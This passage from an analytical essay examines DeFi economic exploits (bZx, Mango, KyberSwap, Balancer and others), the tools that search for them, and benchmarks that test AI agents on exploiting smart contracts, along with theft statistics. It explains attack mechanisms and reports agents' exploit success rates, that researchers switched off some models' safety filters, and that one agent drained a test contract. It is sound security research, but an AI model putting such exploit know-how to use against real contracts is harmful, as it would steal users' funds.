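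The second trade made 6,262 ETH on the copy, but it would not have fit in an Ethereum block in February 2020. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas and limits how much each block can use. The optimized trade needed 11.3 million gas, and the limit was then about 10 million. Qin and colleagues had to cut the purchase from the Kyber reserve to 460 ETH, which reduced the profit to 4,167 ETH, still 75% more than the attacker made.

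The optimizer could not have discovered either attack, because Qin and colleagues gave it the steps and wrote the platforms' formulas by hand. Once someone has the steps, choosing the amounts is a routine calculation, though both attackers chose them poorly.

### Searching for the steps

In *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (2021), Zhou, Qin and colleagues let the computer choose the steps as well. Their two programs, both called DeFiPoser, could choose from 96 actions, such as swapping one token for another on a particular exchange. They tested the programs on 150 days of Ethereum's history, from December 2019 to May 2020.

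One program looks only for arbitrage. It represents tokens as points on a graph and exchange rates as the links between them. A trader who starts with ether, trades through other tokens and returns to ether makes a profit if the rates along the way multiply to more than 1. For example, rates of 0.5, 4 and 0.55 multiply to 1.1, a gain of 10%. Replacing each rate with its negative logarithm turns the multiplication into addition, so a loop is profitable if its numbers add up to less than zero. Route-finding algorithms from the 1950s can find such loops quickly. Because each trade changes the prices, the program has to update the graph after every loop it uses.

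In the first bZx attack, the attacker got no token back for the ether paid to bZx, so the trades did not form a loop of this kind. For such trades, the second program uses a theorem prover, software that determines whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. The prover checks whether some choice of amounts would leave the trader with, say, 10 ETH more and no less of anything else. If so, the program raises the target until it finds the largest profit it can prove possible.

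The main obstacle is that the 96 actions can be combined into 7.4 billion sequences of two to five steps. Zhou and colleagues discarded most of them with a few rules. For instance, a sequence has to begin by spending ether and end by receiving it, and a trader can't immediately reverse a step on the same market. The rules left only 600 sequences, though they may also have removed some profitable ones.

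The arbitrage program would have made an average of 191 ETH a week and the theorem prover 72 ETH, then worth about $77,000 and $29,000. Both needed about six seconds per block, less than half the time Ethereum took to add one, so they could have run live. With flash loans, the trader would have needed less than 1 ETH. But the estimates assume that nobody else was competing for the same trades, and tests on the real contracts confirmed only 43% of the profit the prover predicted.

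To see whether the prover could find the bZx attack, Zhou and colleagues added two actions by hand: borrowing WBTC on Compound and opening the position on bZx. The prover found that the trade had been profitable for 69 days before anyone used it. They report that the profit peaked at 2,291 ETH about a day before the attack, but the block numbers they give for the peak and the attack are about eight hours apart.

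For more than two months, anyone could have made this trade using public information. But Zhou and colleagues knew which two actions to add only because the attack had already happened. The original 96 actions came from Uniswap, Bancor and MakerDAO, and a search limited to those could not have found the trade.

Zhou and colleagues also had to describe each platform's behavior to the prover by hand. *FlashSyn* (Chen, Beillahi and Long, 2022) avoided this work by treating contracts as black boxes. Some contracts are hard to describe. The stablecoin pool in the Harvest attack, for example, sets its prices by repeating a calculation until the answer settles. A standard analysis tool ran out of memory when Chen and colleagues tried it on that calculation.

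FlashSyn calls each contract function thousands of times with different amounts on a private copy of the blockchain and fits a curve to each function's results. It uses the curves to estimate which sequences of calls and amounts would be profitable, then runs the promising ones on the copy. If the actual profit differs from the estimate, it collects more data around that point and corrects the curves.

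Chen and colleagues tested FlashSyn on 14 cases, 12 of them real attacks and two from a set of practice puzzles. It found a profitable trade in every case, taking between six seconds and 70 minutes. It often made less than the attacker, as in one round of the Harvest attack, where it made about $126,000 and the attacker made $338,000. On the first bZx attack it made more than the attacker and sold 48 WBTC, close to the amount from Qin and colleagues' optimizer. The reported profits are approximate, since Chen and colleagues give different figures for some cases in different places.

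FlashSyn also depended on people to choose the actions. For the Harvest attack, Chen and colleagues listed the same four actions the attacker had used. Four actions can make only 256 sequences of four steps, even with repeats. Chen and colleagues also picked attacks that suited the tool, such as those that fit into one transaction. Someone investigating a new platform would first have to work out which of its functions mattered and which other platforms it relied on.

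### Copying an attack without understanding it

Some programs profit from exploits without any model of the market. A bot can watch Ethereum's public queue of pending transactions and test whether one would still be profitable if the bot sent it. If so, the bot sends a copy and pays a higher fee to go first.

Simply copying an attacker's transaction fails if the attacker has written a contract that pays out only to them. Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023) built a tool called APE, described in *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, that also creates its own version of such contracts. They estimate that between August 2021 and July 2022 it could have made $148.96 million on Ethereum and $42.70 million on BNB Smart Chain, a similar blockchain. These figures cover profitable transactions in general, not just attacks.

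Simpler bots that get ahead of other people's transactions were already common. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021) finds that these bots do not rely on advanced programming and that sample code is easy to find. Their owners need to know almost no economics, because the person they copy has already found the target and worked out the trade. An attacker can keep a transaction out of the public queue by sending it directly to the people who produce blocks, but then has to trust them not to copy it.

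Block producers could have a strong reason to take profitable trades for themselves. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the bZx trade was worth 874 times the average reward for producing a block in 2020. They found that an operator with 10% of Ethereum's computing power would profit from rewriting the latest block to capture any trade worth more than four times the reward. Copying can also protect users, because a block producer who copies an attack and takes the money first can return it to its owners. APE's developers suggest using the tool for this.

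### SCONE-bench and the scan of 2,849 contracts

DeFiPoser and FlashSyn need a person to tell them which actions to consider, whereas a language model can read an unfamiliar contract and propose actions itself. The models in these tests work as agents, which can run commands, read the results and try again without help.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, which tests AI agents on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They built it in a project with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the research training program MATS. The cases come from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of past attacks that anyone can rerun. Each agent gets a contract's source code, details of the money the contract holds and a private copy of the blockchain. The agent has an hour to write a program that leaves it with at least 0.1 ETH more than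 it started with, or 0.1 BNB more on BNB Smart Chain.

Ten models, each given eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%), for simulated gains of $550.1 million. But public write-ups exist for many of these attacks, so the solutions may have been in the models' training data.

Xiao and colleagues therefore also reported results for contracts that attackers hit after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of 34 such contracts, worth $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 was the most successful and exploited 13 of the 20 that attackers hit after 1 June 2025. The gains on the newer contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year.

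That growth rate is less reliable than it sounds, because a model's total depends heavily on two contracts, which accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. On one of them, a token called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 attacked every pool that held the token and GPT-5 did not. FPC accounted for nearly all of the $3.7 million that Opus 4.5 took in total. Xiao and colleagues also found that an exploit's profit depended on how much money the contract held, not on how complicated the exploit was.

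Xiao and colleagues conclude that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025, but their result supports a narrower claim. They left out attacks that relied on stolen keys or on tricking people, and they tested the agents on contracts already known to be vulnerable. Each agent also started with a million ETH or BNB, which a real attacker could match only with flash loans, if at all.

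In a separate experiment in October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts that developers had added to BNB Smart Chain over the previous six months. They kept only tokens that people were trading, whose source code was public, and for which exchanges held at least $1,000, which left 2,849.

Each agent found two new flaws, and the exploits were worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so the profit was $218. This figure leaves out the researchers' time and assumes that nobody else would have taken the money first. A real attacker used one of the flaws four days after the agents found it and took about $1,000. Someone else found the other flaw and returned the money to its owners.

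Both were code flaws that the agent could exploit without distorting a price. In one contract, a function meant to estimate a user's rewards also paid them out. In the other, anyone could claim trading fees if the token's creator had not named a recipient. The agent made only about $2,500 from the first flaw, because price impact limited what it could get for the extra tokens in small pools. With the larger pools of June 2025, it could have made nearly $19,000.

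The scan would probably cost less today. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount of text a model had to process for each successful exploit fell by about two thirds over four generations of Claude models. An attacker could also skip contracts that are unlikely to have flaws. But a cheaper scan would not make the targets more valuable, and 2,847 of the 2,849 contracts in this scan yielded nothing.

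### EVMbench and a test on new incidents

In February 2026, OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, which tests AI agents on finding, repairing and exploiting flaws. Its 120 flaws come from 40 contests in which independent auditors searched a project's code for mistakes, so attackers had not necessarily used them. The best agent found 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a smaller selection. Hints from a person raised an agent's score on the exploitation task from 65.2% to 95.7%. EVMbench concludes that the main difficulty was finding a flaw, not exploiting it.

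Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, questioned that conclusion. They noted that about 36 of the 40 projects predated August 2025, so the models might have seen the published audit reports. They repeated the tests with more combinations of models and software and got similar results. The best agent found 47.5% of the flaws, and the best exploitation score was 61.1%. They then collected 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026, by which time every model they tested had finished training.

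On the new incidents, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that Peng and colleagues could score. But none of the five agents they asked to exploit the flaws made a profitable attack in 110 attempts, even with six hours for each attempt and a copy of the blockchain from just before the real attack. According to the researchers, the agents spent most of their time reading code and checking balances without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions, and others could not combine the loans, approvals and trades in the right order.

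The sample of 22 incidents is so small that an agent able to exploit one in ten would still fail on all of them about 10% of the time. Zhou works at BlockSec, which sells security services and would benefit from a finding that companies still need human auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest because they sell the models. But anyone can check the results, since Peng and colleagues have published their data and test programs.

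### CyberChainBench

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger test that uses 541 attacks from the DeFiHackLabs collection. Its exploitation test covers 200 of them. An agent's score on each is its profit divided by what the real attacker made, capped at 100%. Agents have 30 minutes and a tool that runs their program on a copy of the blockchain and reports the profit.

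OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 43.7%, at a cost of $2.39 per case, and made $57.4 million in simulated profit. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45 per case, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% at $0.37. As in SCONE-bench, a few large cases determine the dollar totals. GPT-5.4 scored 43.3%, almost the same as GPT-5.5, but made less than half as much simulated profit.

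Running GPT-5.5 on all 200 cases would cost about $480, a tiny fraction of $57.4 million. But each of these contracts was already known to have a valuable flaw. Huang and colleagues also told the agents which function contained the flaw and what type it was, because they wanted to measure exploit writing separately from flaw finding. An attacker without such a list would also have to pay to check sound contracts, which accounted for most of the cost of Xiao and colleagues' scan.

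Many agents made no profit for a long time, then got a small test trade to work and scaled it up to the full amount within a few more attempts. This fits what Qin and colleagues found with their optimizer in 2020, that choosing the amounts is easy once the steps are known.

The four sets of results differ so much mainly because of what each test gave the agents.

| Test | Targets | What the agent received | Best agent's exploitation score |
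|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, newer cases | 20 contracts that attackers hit after 1 June 2025 | Source code, balances, a million ETH or BNB, eight attempts of one hour | 65% |
| EVMbench | Selected flaws from audit contests | A local copy of the contracts | 72.2% |
| Peng and colleagues' incidents | 22 attacks after mid-February 2026 | A copy of the blockchain, six hours, no hints | 0% |
| CyberChainBench | 200 past attacks | The type of flaw and its location, a tool that reports profit, 30 minutes | 43.7% |

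Three of these tests ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the same software, Claude Code. It scored 58.3% when Peng and colleagues repeated EVMbench's exploitation task and 37.4% on CyberChainBench, but failed on all 22 new incidents. The hints are the most obvious reason it did better on CyberChainBench than on the incidents, and EVMbench's results show how much hints can help. Huang and colleagues also had special access that let them switch off some models' safety filters, which an ordinary customer could not do.

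Memorization may also explain part of it. Opus 4.7's exploitation score was 44.9% on incidents before 2025 and 38.8% on those from 2025 onwards. Huang and colleagues treat all the later incidents as new to the models, but some were probably in Opus 4.7's training data, since Xiao and colleagues counted only attacks after 1 June 2025 as new to Opus 4.5, an older model. Opus 4.7's score on new attacks could therefore be lower than 38.8%.

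GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were the newest models in any of these tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The scores indicate what agents could do in the first half of 2026.

Agents were worse at repairing contracts than at attacking them. GPT-5.5 repaired 23.4% of the contracts in the repair part of CyberChainBench. The easiest way to stop an attack is to make a function refuse every request, but a repair counts only if it blocks the original attack and ordinary users can still use the contract. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the repairs also kept the contract working for ordinary users.

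Hiding a contract's source code would make the agents' job harder, but users rely on the code to check what the contract does. Hiding it would also be an incomplete defense, because about a fifth of the contracts in CyberChainBench had no public source code and attackers had exploited them anyway. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) argues that a practical defense has to keep the source public and still work when attackers run their own models. Safety filters that a company builds into its product don't meet the second condition.

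### Price manipulation and code flaws

Huang and colleagues sort their 541 attacks into five types. Price manipulation accounts for 23%, and accounting errors, including rounding mistakes like Balancer's, account for 32%. The rest are failures to control who can use a function, failures to check what users send, and reentrancy, in which an attacker calls a contract again before it has finished updating its records. The paper reports its main exploitation results by difficulty rather than by type, which leaves only indirect evidence on whether agents are as good at price manipulation as at exploiting code flaws.

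Some of it suggests that they are worse. *EvoPoC* (2026), which presents a system for generating exploits automatically, describes a real attack in which someone used a token's fee rules to distort the price in a pool. In five attempts, a language model identified price manipulation every time and correctly explained how the attack worked three times, but it never produced a working exploit. This is one case, which the system's developers chose to show why their method was needed. Still, the model could clearly identify the general idea but failed to work out how the token, the pool and the flash loan would affect one another.

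Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual cases. All or nearly all agents detected six of the 22 new incidents, most of which involved a clear mistake in one function. In an older audit of the lending platform Abracadabra, only two of 26 agents noticed that someone could manipulate a price oracle, and none noticed a rounding error. In an exploitation task involving a market where a formula set the prices, the best agent gave itself unprotected administrator powers and drained about 1.4 ETH, but no agent managed the two exploits that depended on how the contract shared out its fees.

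The agents also did poorly on flaws that have nothing to do with prices. All 26 missed two flaws in how a digital wallet checked signatures, and only one noticed that someone could reuse an instruction from one blockchain on another. The agents struggled when they had to follow an effect through several contracts, and price manipulation nearly always requires that.

CyberChainBench offers some evidence the other way. Huang and colleagues used a language model to rate the difficulty of each case. Easy cases take a single step, such as calling a function that should have been private. Medium cases usually take several steps and often a flash loan, as most price manipulation does. GPT-5.5 scored 39.8% on the easy cases, 50.5% on the medium ones and 33.2% on the hard ones, and Opus 4.7's scores followed the same pattern. When given the flaw's type and location, the strongest agents did no worse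 on trades with several steps than on single-step ones.

When the agents had to name the flaw themselves, their most common mistake was to label an accounting error as price manipulation. Human researchers also disagree about where the line between the two falls. An agent that makes this mistake may look for a price to distort instead of a calculation that the contract gets wrong.

These tests also leave out economic exploits that take time or depend on other exchanges and traders. Nearly all of the attacks in CyberChainBench fit into one atomic transaction, because DeFiHackLabs reproduces each attack that way. Eisenberg's trade on Mango took half an hour and included purchases on FTX and AscendEX, which a copy of a blockchain does not contain. A copy also has no other traders, so an agent could sell CRV until the price collapsed without Egorov depositing more collateral.

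## How much stolen cryptocurrency is taken this way

Economic exploits account for a small part of the cryptocurrency that thieves take. Wu and colleagues estimate that the 276 attacks they collected, which span five and a half years, caused $524 million in losses. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion, twelve times as much, from the exchange Binance after breaking into employees' computers.

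Most yearly totals come from companies that sell security or tracing services, mainly Chainalysis, TRM Labs and SlowMist. Academic surveys supply most of the detail on individual methods. Figures from different sources are hard to compare because each source classifies thefts differently.

### Sorting thefts by method

The simplest way to count these thefts is by victim. OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* (2023) reports Chainalysis's finding that thieves took $3.8 billion in 2022, over 82% of it from DeFi projects. That share includes every method of theft. In March 2022, for example, someone took $624 million from Ronin Bridge after using a backdoor to obtain the signatures that approve transfers. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2022) lists the case under leaked private keys, the secret codes that authorize payments from an account.

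TRM Labs classifies thefts by method, separating smart contract exploits from infrastructure attacks, which target keys, passwords and the systems that approve transfers. Its report *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts the two largest thefts of the first half of 2026 as infrastructure attacks, although the victims, Drift and KelpDAO, were DeFi projects. They lost $577 million between them. If thefts were classified by victim instead, these two alone would bring DeFi's share of the half-year's losses to 59%, and smaller exploits of DeFi projects would add to it.

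Li and colleagues group some attacks by the tool the attacker used. They list seven flash loan attacks from October 2020 to April 2022, with losses of $647 million. But a flash loan is only a way to fund an attack. They note that the attacks on Grim Finance and Popsicle Finance also used flash loans, but put them under other headings. They list Vee Finance, which lost $37 million after someone distorted the pool price that its oracle read, under "other bugs". The $647 million is therefore not the total lost to price manipulation or to attacks that used flash loans. *DeFiScreener* has the same overlap, with flash loan attacks and oracle manipulation as separate types among its 26.

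Sorting attacks by cause takes the most work, because somebody has to reconstruct each one. Zhou and colleagues found that attacks on price oracles were the most common type, at 15% of incidents up to April 2022. Wu and colleagues studied 276 attacks and examined which of the victim's assumptions had failed in each.

| What failed | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The contract trusted a price that was wrong, out of date or easy to move | 93 | 34% |
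| Someone could change a pool's balances or records in ways its design did not allow for | 101 | 37% |
| The contract's own accounts were wrong | 54 | 20% |
| The contract set no effective limit on a trade, or used figures before updating them | 28 | 10% |

Only about a third of these attacks, then, resemble the second bZx attack.

### Why the totals differ

TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) gives a total of $2.87 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, from nearly 150 hacks. SlowMist counted $2.935 billion in 200 incidents, according to Unlock Blockchain, and Chainalysis counted $3.4 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

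Thefts from individuals probably explain much of the gap. Chainalysis counts break-ins to personal wallets, and Asia Times reports that these would have made up 37% of the 2025 total without the theft from the exchange Bybit. Subtracting these break-ins, which come to about $700 million, would lower Chainalysis's total to about $2.7 billion, close to the others. TRM Labs leaves phishing and scams out of its hack figures.

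The totals also change after publication. TRM Labs first counted 75 hacks and $2.1 billion stolen in the first half of 2025, according to Cryptonewz's *H1 2025 ‘Marks a Pivotal Shift in Crypto Hacking’* (2025), but now counts 83 hacks and $2.3 billion. Thomson Reuters explains that tracing companies report only what they can establish with near certainty, so they miss a lot of crime. Thefts from large exchanges are hard to miss, but a theft from a small token's pool may never be counted.

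Estimates of the loss can differ even for a single exploit. Li and colleagues put Harvest's loss at $24 million, while the usual figure is about $33 million. Wu and colleagues put Moonwell's November 2025 loss at $1 million, while Molly White puts it at $3.7 million.

TRM Labs estimated that infrastructure attacks took $2.2 billion in 2025, according to TodayOnChain. Wu and colleagues cite $611 million in losses related to smart contracts that year, which is consistent with the rest of TRM Labs' total.

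| Period | Source | Losses by method |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to April 2022, large incidents only | Li and colleagues | Flash loans $647 million; leaked keys $1.09 billion; reentrancy and arithmetic errors $184 million; a mixed group besides |
| 2022 | Chainalysis, in OCCRP | $3.8 billion in all, over 82% of it from DeFi projects by any method |
| 2025 | TRM Labs | Infrastructure attacks $2.2 billion; everything else about $0.7 billion |
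| First half of 2026 | TRM Labs | Infrastructure attacks about $740 million; everything else about $230 million |
| October 2020 to March 2026 | Wu and colleagues | Economic exploits and related accounting errors $524 million |

bZx's own history has the same proportions. Its lenders lost about $1.3 million in the two attacks of February 2020. In November 2021 a leaked private key cost the platform $55 million, by Li and colleagues' count.

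### Bybit and Binance

The two largest thefts on record both began with thieves targeting people. In February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. According to *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026), the thieves had compromised the laptop of a software developer at another company, whose platform was involved in Bybit's transfers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor.

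In its first statement on the theft, Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pointed to one engineer's laptop, but its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, soon added that the attacker had not simply used one engineer's permissions, according to ITPro's *The Binance hack explained* (2026). Binance published a fuller account in its incident report on 3 November, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

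- In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
- In September someone posing as a project director approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
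- On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers.
- Nine days later they used stolen credentials to make Binance's own systems approve the withdrawals.

Most of this comes from Binance, which has an interest in describing its attackers as sophisticated. Binance has since hired the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its procedures, according to Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*.

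The attackers needed almost no knowledge of economics. In The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026), Simone Imbrescia of the security firm Immunefi says that the program they ran on the blockchain was only about 130 lines long and that the hard part can be getting access. They also lost 12% when they traded, swapping $325 million in stablecoins for ether worth $285 million in nearly 20 minutes. They could afford the loss because they had stolen the coins.

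The thieves needed five months, false identities, malware that Binance's security software did not recognize, and knowledge of who inside the company could do what. Outsiders cannot look up that knowledge on a ledger. The potential reward is also much larger than at a lending platform, because an economic exploit can take no more than the target's contracts hold, whereas Binance still had $134.6 billion in reserves after the theft. The Block's *Binance* (2026) puts the loss at about 4.4% of the exchange's holdings.

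The FBI attributed this theft to TraderTraitor as well, and North Korea denies it. The Korea Times' *Binance says all asset losses from N. Korea-linked cyberattack covered* (2026) reports that Binance said on 12 November that it had covered the missing assets with more than $6.34 billion of its own money. By 3 November various parties had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. On 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi issued a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion against the unknown thieves, according to InfoCity's *Binance получила постановление суда ADGM для содействия возврату активов* (2026).

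### More exploits, mostly small

The largest thefts have grown, while smart contract exploits have become more frequent but mostly stayed small. TRM Labs counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, and 125 of the 207 were smart contract exploits. The median loss per hack was $219,000, but a few very large thefts raised the mean to $4.7 million.

These two figures cover all hacks, but a rough upper limit for contract exploits can be calculated from the same report. Infrastructure attacks took about 76% of the $972 million lost, and a physical robbery took another $24 million. That leaves at most about $210 million for the 125 exploits, or an average of $1.7 million each. TRM Labs doesn't separate economic exploits from code flaws within that group.

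Wu and colleagues separate economic exploits from other attacks. The ten largest on their list, from January 2025 to March 2026, took $62 million in total. GMX, a perpetual futures exchange, lost $42 million of that, and the tenth largest attack took only $105,500. The list omits the attack on YieldBlox, which lost more than $10 million. It also omits the $128 million attack on Balancer, perhaps because the researchers regard Balancer's rounding error as a different kind of flaw.

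The seven entries from 2025 total about $55 million, or 2% of the stolen cryptocurrency TRM Labs counted that year. Including Balancer would raise the share to about 6%. For 2021, the five flash loan attacks in Li and colleagues' list took $441 million, or 13% of the $3.3 billion Chainalysis counted. The two lists follow different rules, so it is uncertain how far the share fell, but losses from stolen keys clearly grew much faster than losses from economic exploits.

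The sums are small partly because of the kind of project attacked. In 72 of the 276 attacks Wu and colleagues studied, the weakness was in a token's own code, which could change the balances of the pool where the token traded. In February 2026, for example, a token called XDK removed some of its own units from its pool whenever someone sold it there, but left the other token's balance unchanged. With less XDK in the pool, its price rose, and an attacker who had bought some beforehand sold it back at the higher price. Wu and colleagues rarely found this mistake among 91 comparable flaws from audit contests, and they think security-conscious projects have learned to avoid it. If so, many of the victims are small projects that never paid for a careful review, and such projects seldom hold much money.

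According to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*, Chainalysis found that DeFi losses among larger projects stayed low in 2025 even though deposits had recovered, and it suggested that security had improved. It gave the example of the lender Venus, which paused its platform and recovered its funds after Hexagate, a monitoring service owned by Chainalysis, had detected suspicious activity 18 hours before the attack.

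Losses from oracle and price manipulation were much worse in August 2026, at $135.87 million by Quantstamp's count. That is a quarter of what Wu and colleagues found for the previous five and a half years, although the operators of Cronos reversed much of the largest theft. It is still less than 2% of the combined $7.3 billion that thieves took from Binance and in the first half of the year.

### Whether AI tools are behind the increase

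Several security companies say thieves now use AI to find and exploit weaknesses. They could be right, but most of their evidence is indirect.

Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reported in May that, according to TRM Labs, the attackers behind April's two large thefts "appear to have used" AI to choose targets and design exploits. The argument was based on a leap in the attacks' sophistication, which a state-backed group could also have achieved by spending more time or recruiting better people. TRM Labs sells tracing and monitoring services, so more dangerous attackers are good for its business. In its own half-year report, TRM Labs called both thefts infrastructure compromises, attributed the record number of incidents to the growing number of projects to attack, and did not mention AI.

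The Binance theft is the best documented case involving AI, though the AI belonged to the victim. The day after the theft, Immunefi's head of security, Goncalo Magalhaes, told The National that he saw no sign that the attackers had used AI, although he thought it had made weaknesses easy to find. Binance's later report described its internal AI tool as part of the attackers' route to the wallets. According to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, the first engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool when he downloaded the tampered software. Neither fact means that a model planned the theft or looked for the weakness.

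The rise in small exploits is what we would expect if AI had made it easier to search for flaws. Xiao and colleagues' agents found flaws worth a few thousand dollars each, too little to justify days of a skilled person's time. But SlowMist's count of incidents fell from 410 in 2024 to 200 in 2025, even though the models improved a great deal that year. Peng and colleagues also tested agents on 22 real attacks from 2026, and the agents could not reproduce any of them. The models have become stronger since then, so this result is better evidence against AI as the explanation for early 2026 than for the months that followed.

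BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that thieves took at least $36.7 million in six months from projects with unpublished source code, and that Chainalysis connected this to AI. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* puts the number of projects at five. Such projects publish only the compiled form of their contracts, which is much harder for a person to read than source code. If AI has made compiled code easy to read, attackers should now be robbing these projects more often.

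Five cases are too few to establish a surge, and CyberChainBench's collection of past attacks already includes many contracts without public source code. Wu and colleagues tried two detection tools that need source code, and both failed for lack of it on 36 of the 276 attacks (13%) and on 38 of 441 established DeFi applications that nobody had attacked (9%). So contracts with hidden code were only slightly more common among the victims, over a period that mostly predates capable agents. Established applications are also an imperfect comparison, because many of the victims were small tokens. Testing for a surge would require the share of unpublished contracts among similar projects, before and after the models improved.

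Crowdfund Insider says models can find arithmetic errors, missing access controls and missing checks on user input in compiled code. These are all code flaws, so even if Chainalysis is right about AI, its finding provides little evidence about attacks that depend on how prices, loans and other traders will respond.

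## What each exploit required: theory, facts, skill, capital and people

The eight main attacks all required some general theory, specific facts, programming skill and money, but in very different proportions. A few also depended on other people, such as exchange staff who checked identities or validators who could refuse to pay out a winning bet. The table lists the cases by date.

| Case | General theory | Decisive facts, and where to find them | Programming | Own money at risk | People to deceive or bargain with | What the attacker kept |
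|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bZx, 15 February 2020 | Price impact, arbitrage, walking away from a bad loan | A collateral check that did not run (code); a thin pool (ledger) | One transaction across five platforms | $132 in fees, then two days of price risk | None | About $316,000 |
| bZx, 18 February 2020 | Price impact, lending against overvalued collateral | Which two sources priced sUSD, and who sold it at a dollar (code and ledger) | One transaction with six steps | $119 in fees | None | $634,900 |
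| Indexed Finance, October 2021 | A distorted price misvalues a whole fund | The valuation formula, and a gift that escaped the deposit limit (code) | A month's work | About $11,000 in fees | None | $16 million, under a court freeze; the trader is a fugitive |
| Mango Markets, October 2022 | Price impact, borrowing against unrealized gains | The oracle's three exchanges, their order books, Mango's risk limits (public) | Little | Up to $14 million | Exchanges that checked identity; afterwards, MNGO holders | About $37 million after the settlement, then arrest |
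| Aave, November 2022 | Falling prices force liquidations | Size of the CRV pool and of Egorov's loan (ledger) | Little | $63 million | Nobody to deceive, but CRV holders had to sell | Nothing; lost $10 million to $17 million |
| KyberSwap, November 2023 | Buying low and selling high | A rounding error in one calculation (code) | Specialist | Fees | None for the trade; afterwards, the company | $48 million, partly frozen; the accused man is a fugitive |
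| Hyperliquid, March 2025 | Price impact, leaving someone else with the losing side | The vault takes over failed positions (exchange rules) | Little | $7.2 million | Nobody to deceive, but validators had to accept the market price | Nothing on the exchange; lost up to $0.9 million there |
| Balancer, November 2025 | Underpriced shares are worth buying | A conversion that always rounded down (code) | Specialist | Fees | None | $128 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered |

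All five attacks that ran inside atomic transactions made money, and the attackers did not have to persuade anyone beforehand. The three slower attacks put millions of dollars at risk, and only the Mango trade made money. This comparison overstates how often atomic attacks succeed, because failed ones cost a fee and are rarely written up. BlockSec found several failed attempts against Indexed alone.

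Programming skill and economic knowledge could partly substitute for each other. The KyberSwap and Balancer attackers needed unusual programming skill but hardly any economics. Eisenberg could probably have placed his Mango orders by hand, but his plan depended on how a market, a lender and other traders would behave over half an hour.

### Whether economic theory is a direct route to money

These exploits are among the best examples for anyone arguing that economic theory leads straight to money. Any first-year economics course covers the theory, and the profit condition for a false price is one line of arithmetic. No attacker in the table needed a job in finance or an informant inside the target. *EvoPoC* models an attacker whose only sources of information are compiled contracts, descriptions of their functions, past transactions and public disclosures, and it describes this as the profile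 of attackers in real incidents. The returns were also enormous. By Qin and colleagues' figures, the second bZx attacker gained more than 5,000 times what they paid in fees.

Knowing the theory was not enough, or many more people would have carried out these exploits. The idea behind the second bZx attack was public, and samczsun had published an article about it five months earlier. He had come across it in a Twitter exchange in which the Uniswap project explained the problem. Zhou, Qin and colleagues estimate that the first bZx trade had been profitable for 69 days. Thousands of people who traded on these platforms every day understood price impact.

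Samczsun worked mostly on finding out which contract read which price. After bZx blocked his first two tests, he checked every source that Kyber's staff had approved for each token on bZx's list until he found one that drew on Uniswap. One of bZx's fixes had failed because its developers misunderstood how Kyber calculates a rate between two tokens when neither is ether. An economist would not know this without reading Kyber's contracts.

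The profit formula from the second bZx attack likewise comes from theory, but every quantity in it, from the collateral ratio to the cost of moving the price, is a fact about one target at one moment. For nearly every lender at nearly every moment, these facts mean the attack would lose money.

Theory and facts are not always enough. Dillon Kellar, who co-founded Indexed, had the same theory and the same code as Medjedovic, but only Medjedovic noticed, through attention, persistence or luck, that a gift would bypass the deposit limit.

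Eisenberg's two trades in late 2022 come close to a natural experiment. He gained about $37 million on Mango in October and lost at least $10 million on Aave in November. He understood price impact equally well both times, but in the second trade the people on the other side had more money and more time.

Three of the eight exploits depended on code flaws that no general theory could have predicted. Economic knowledge helped those attackers only in collecting the money that the flaws released.

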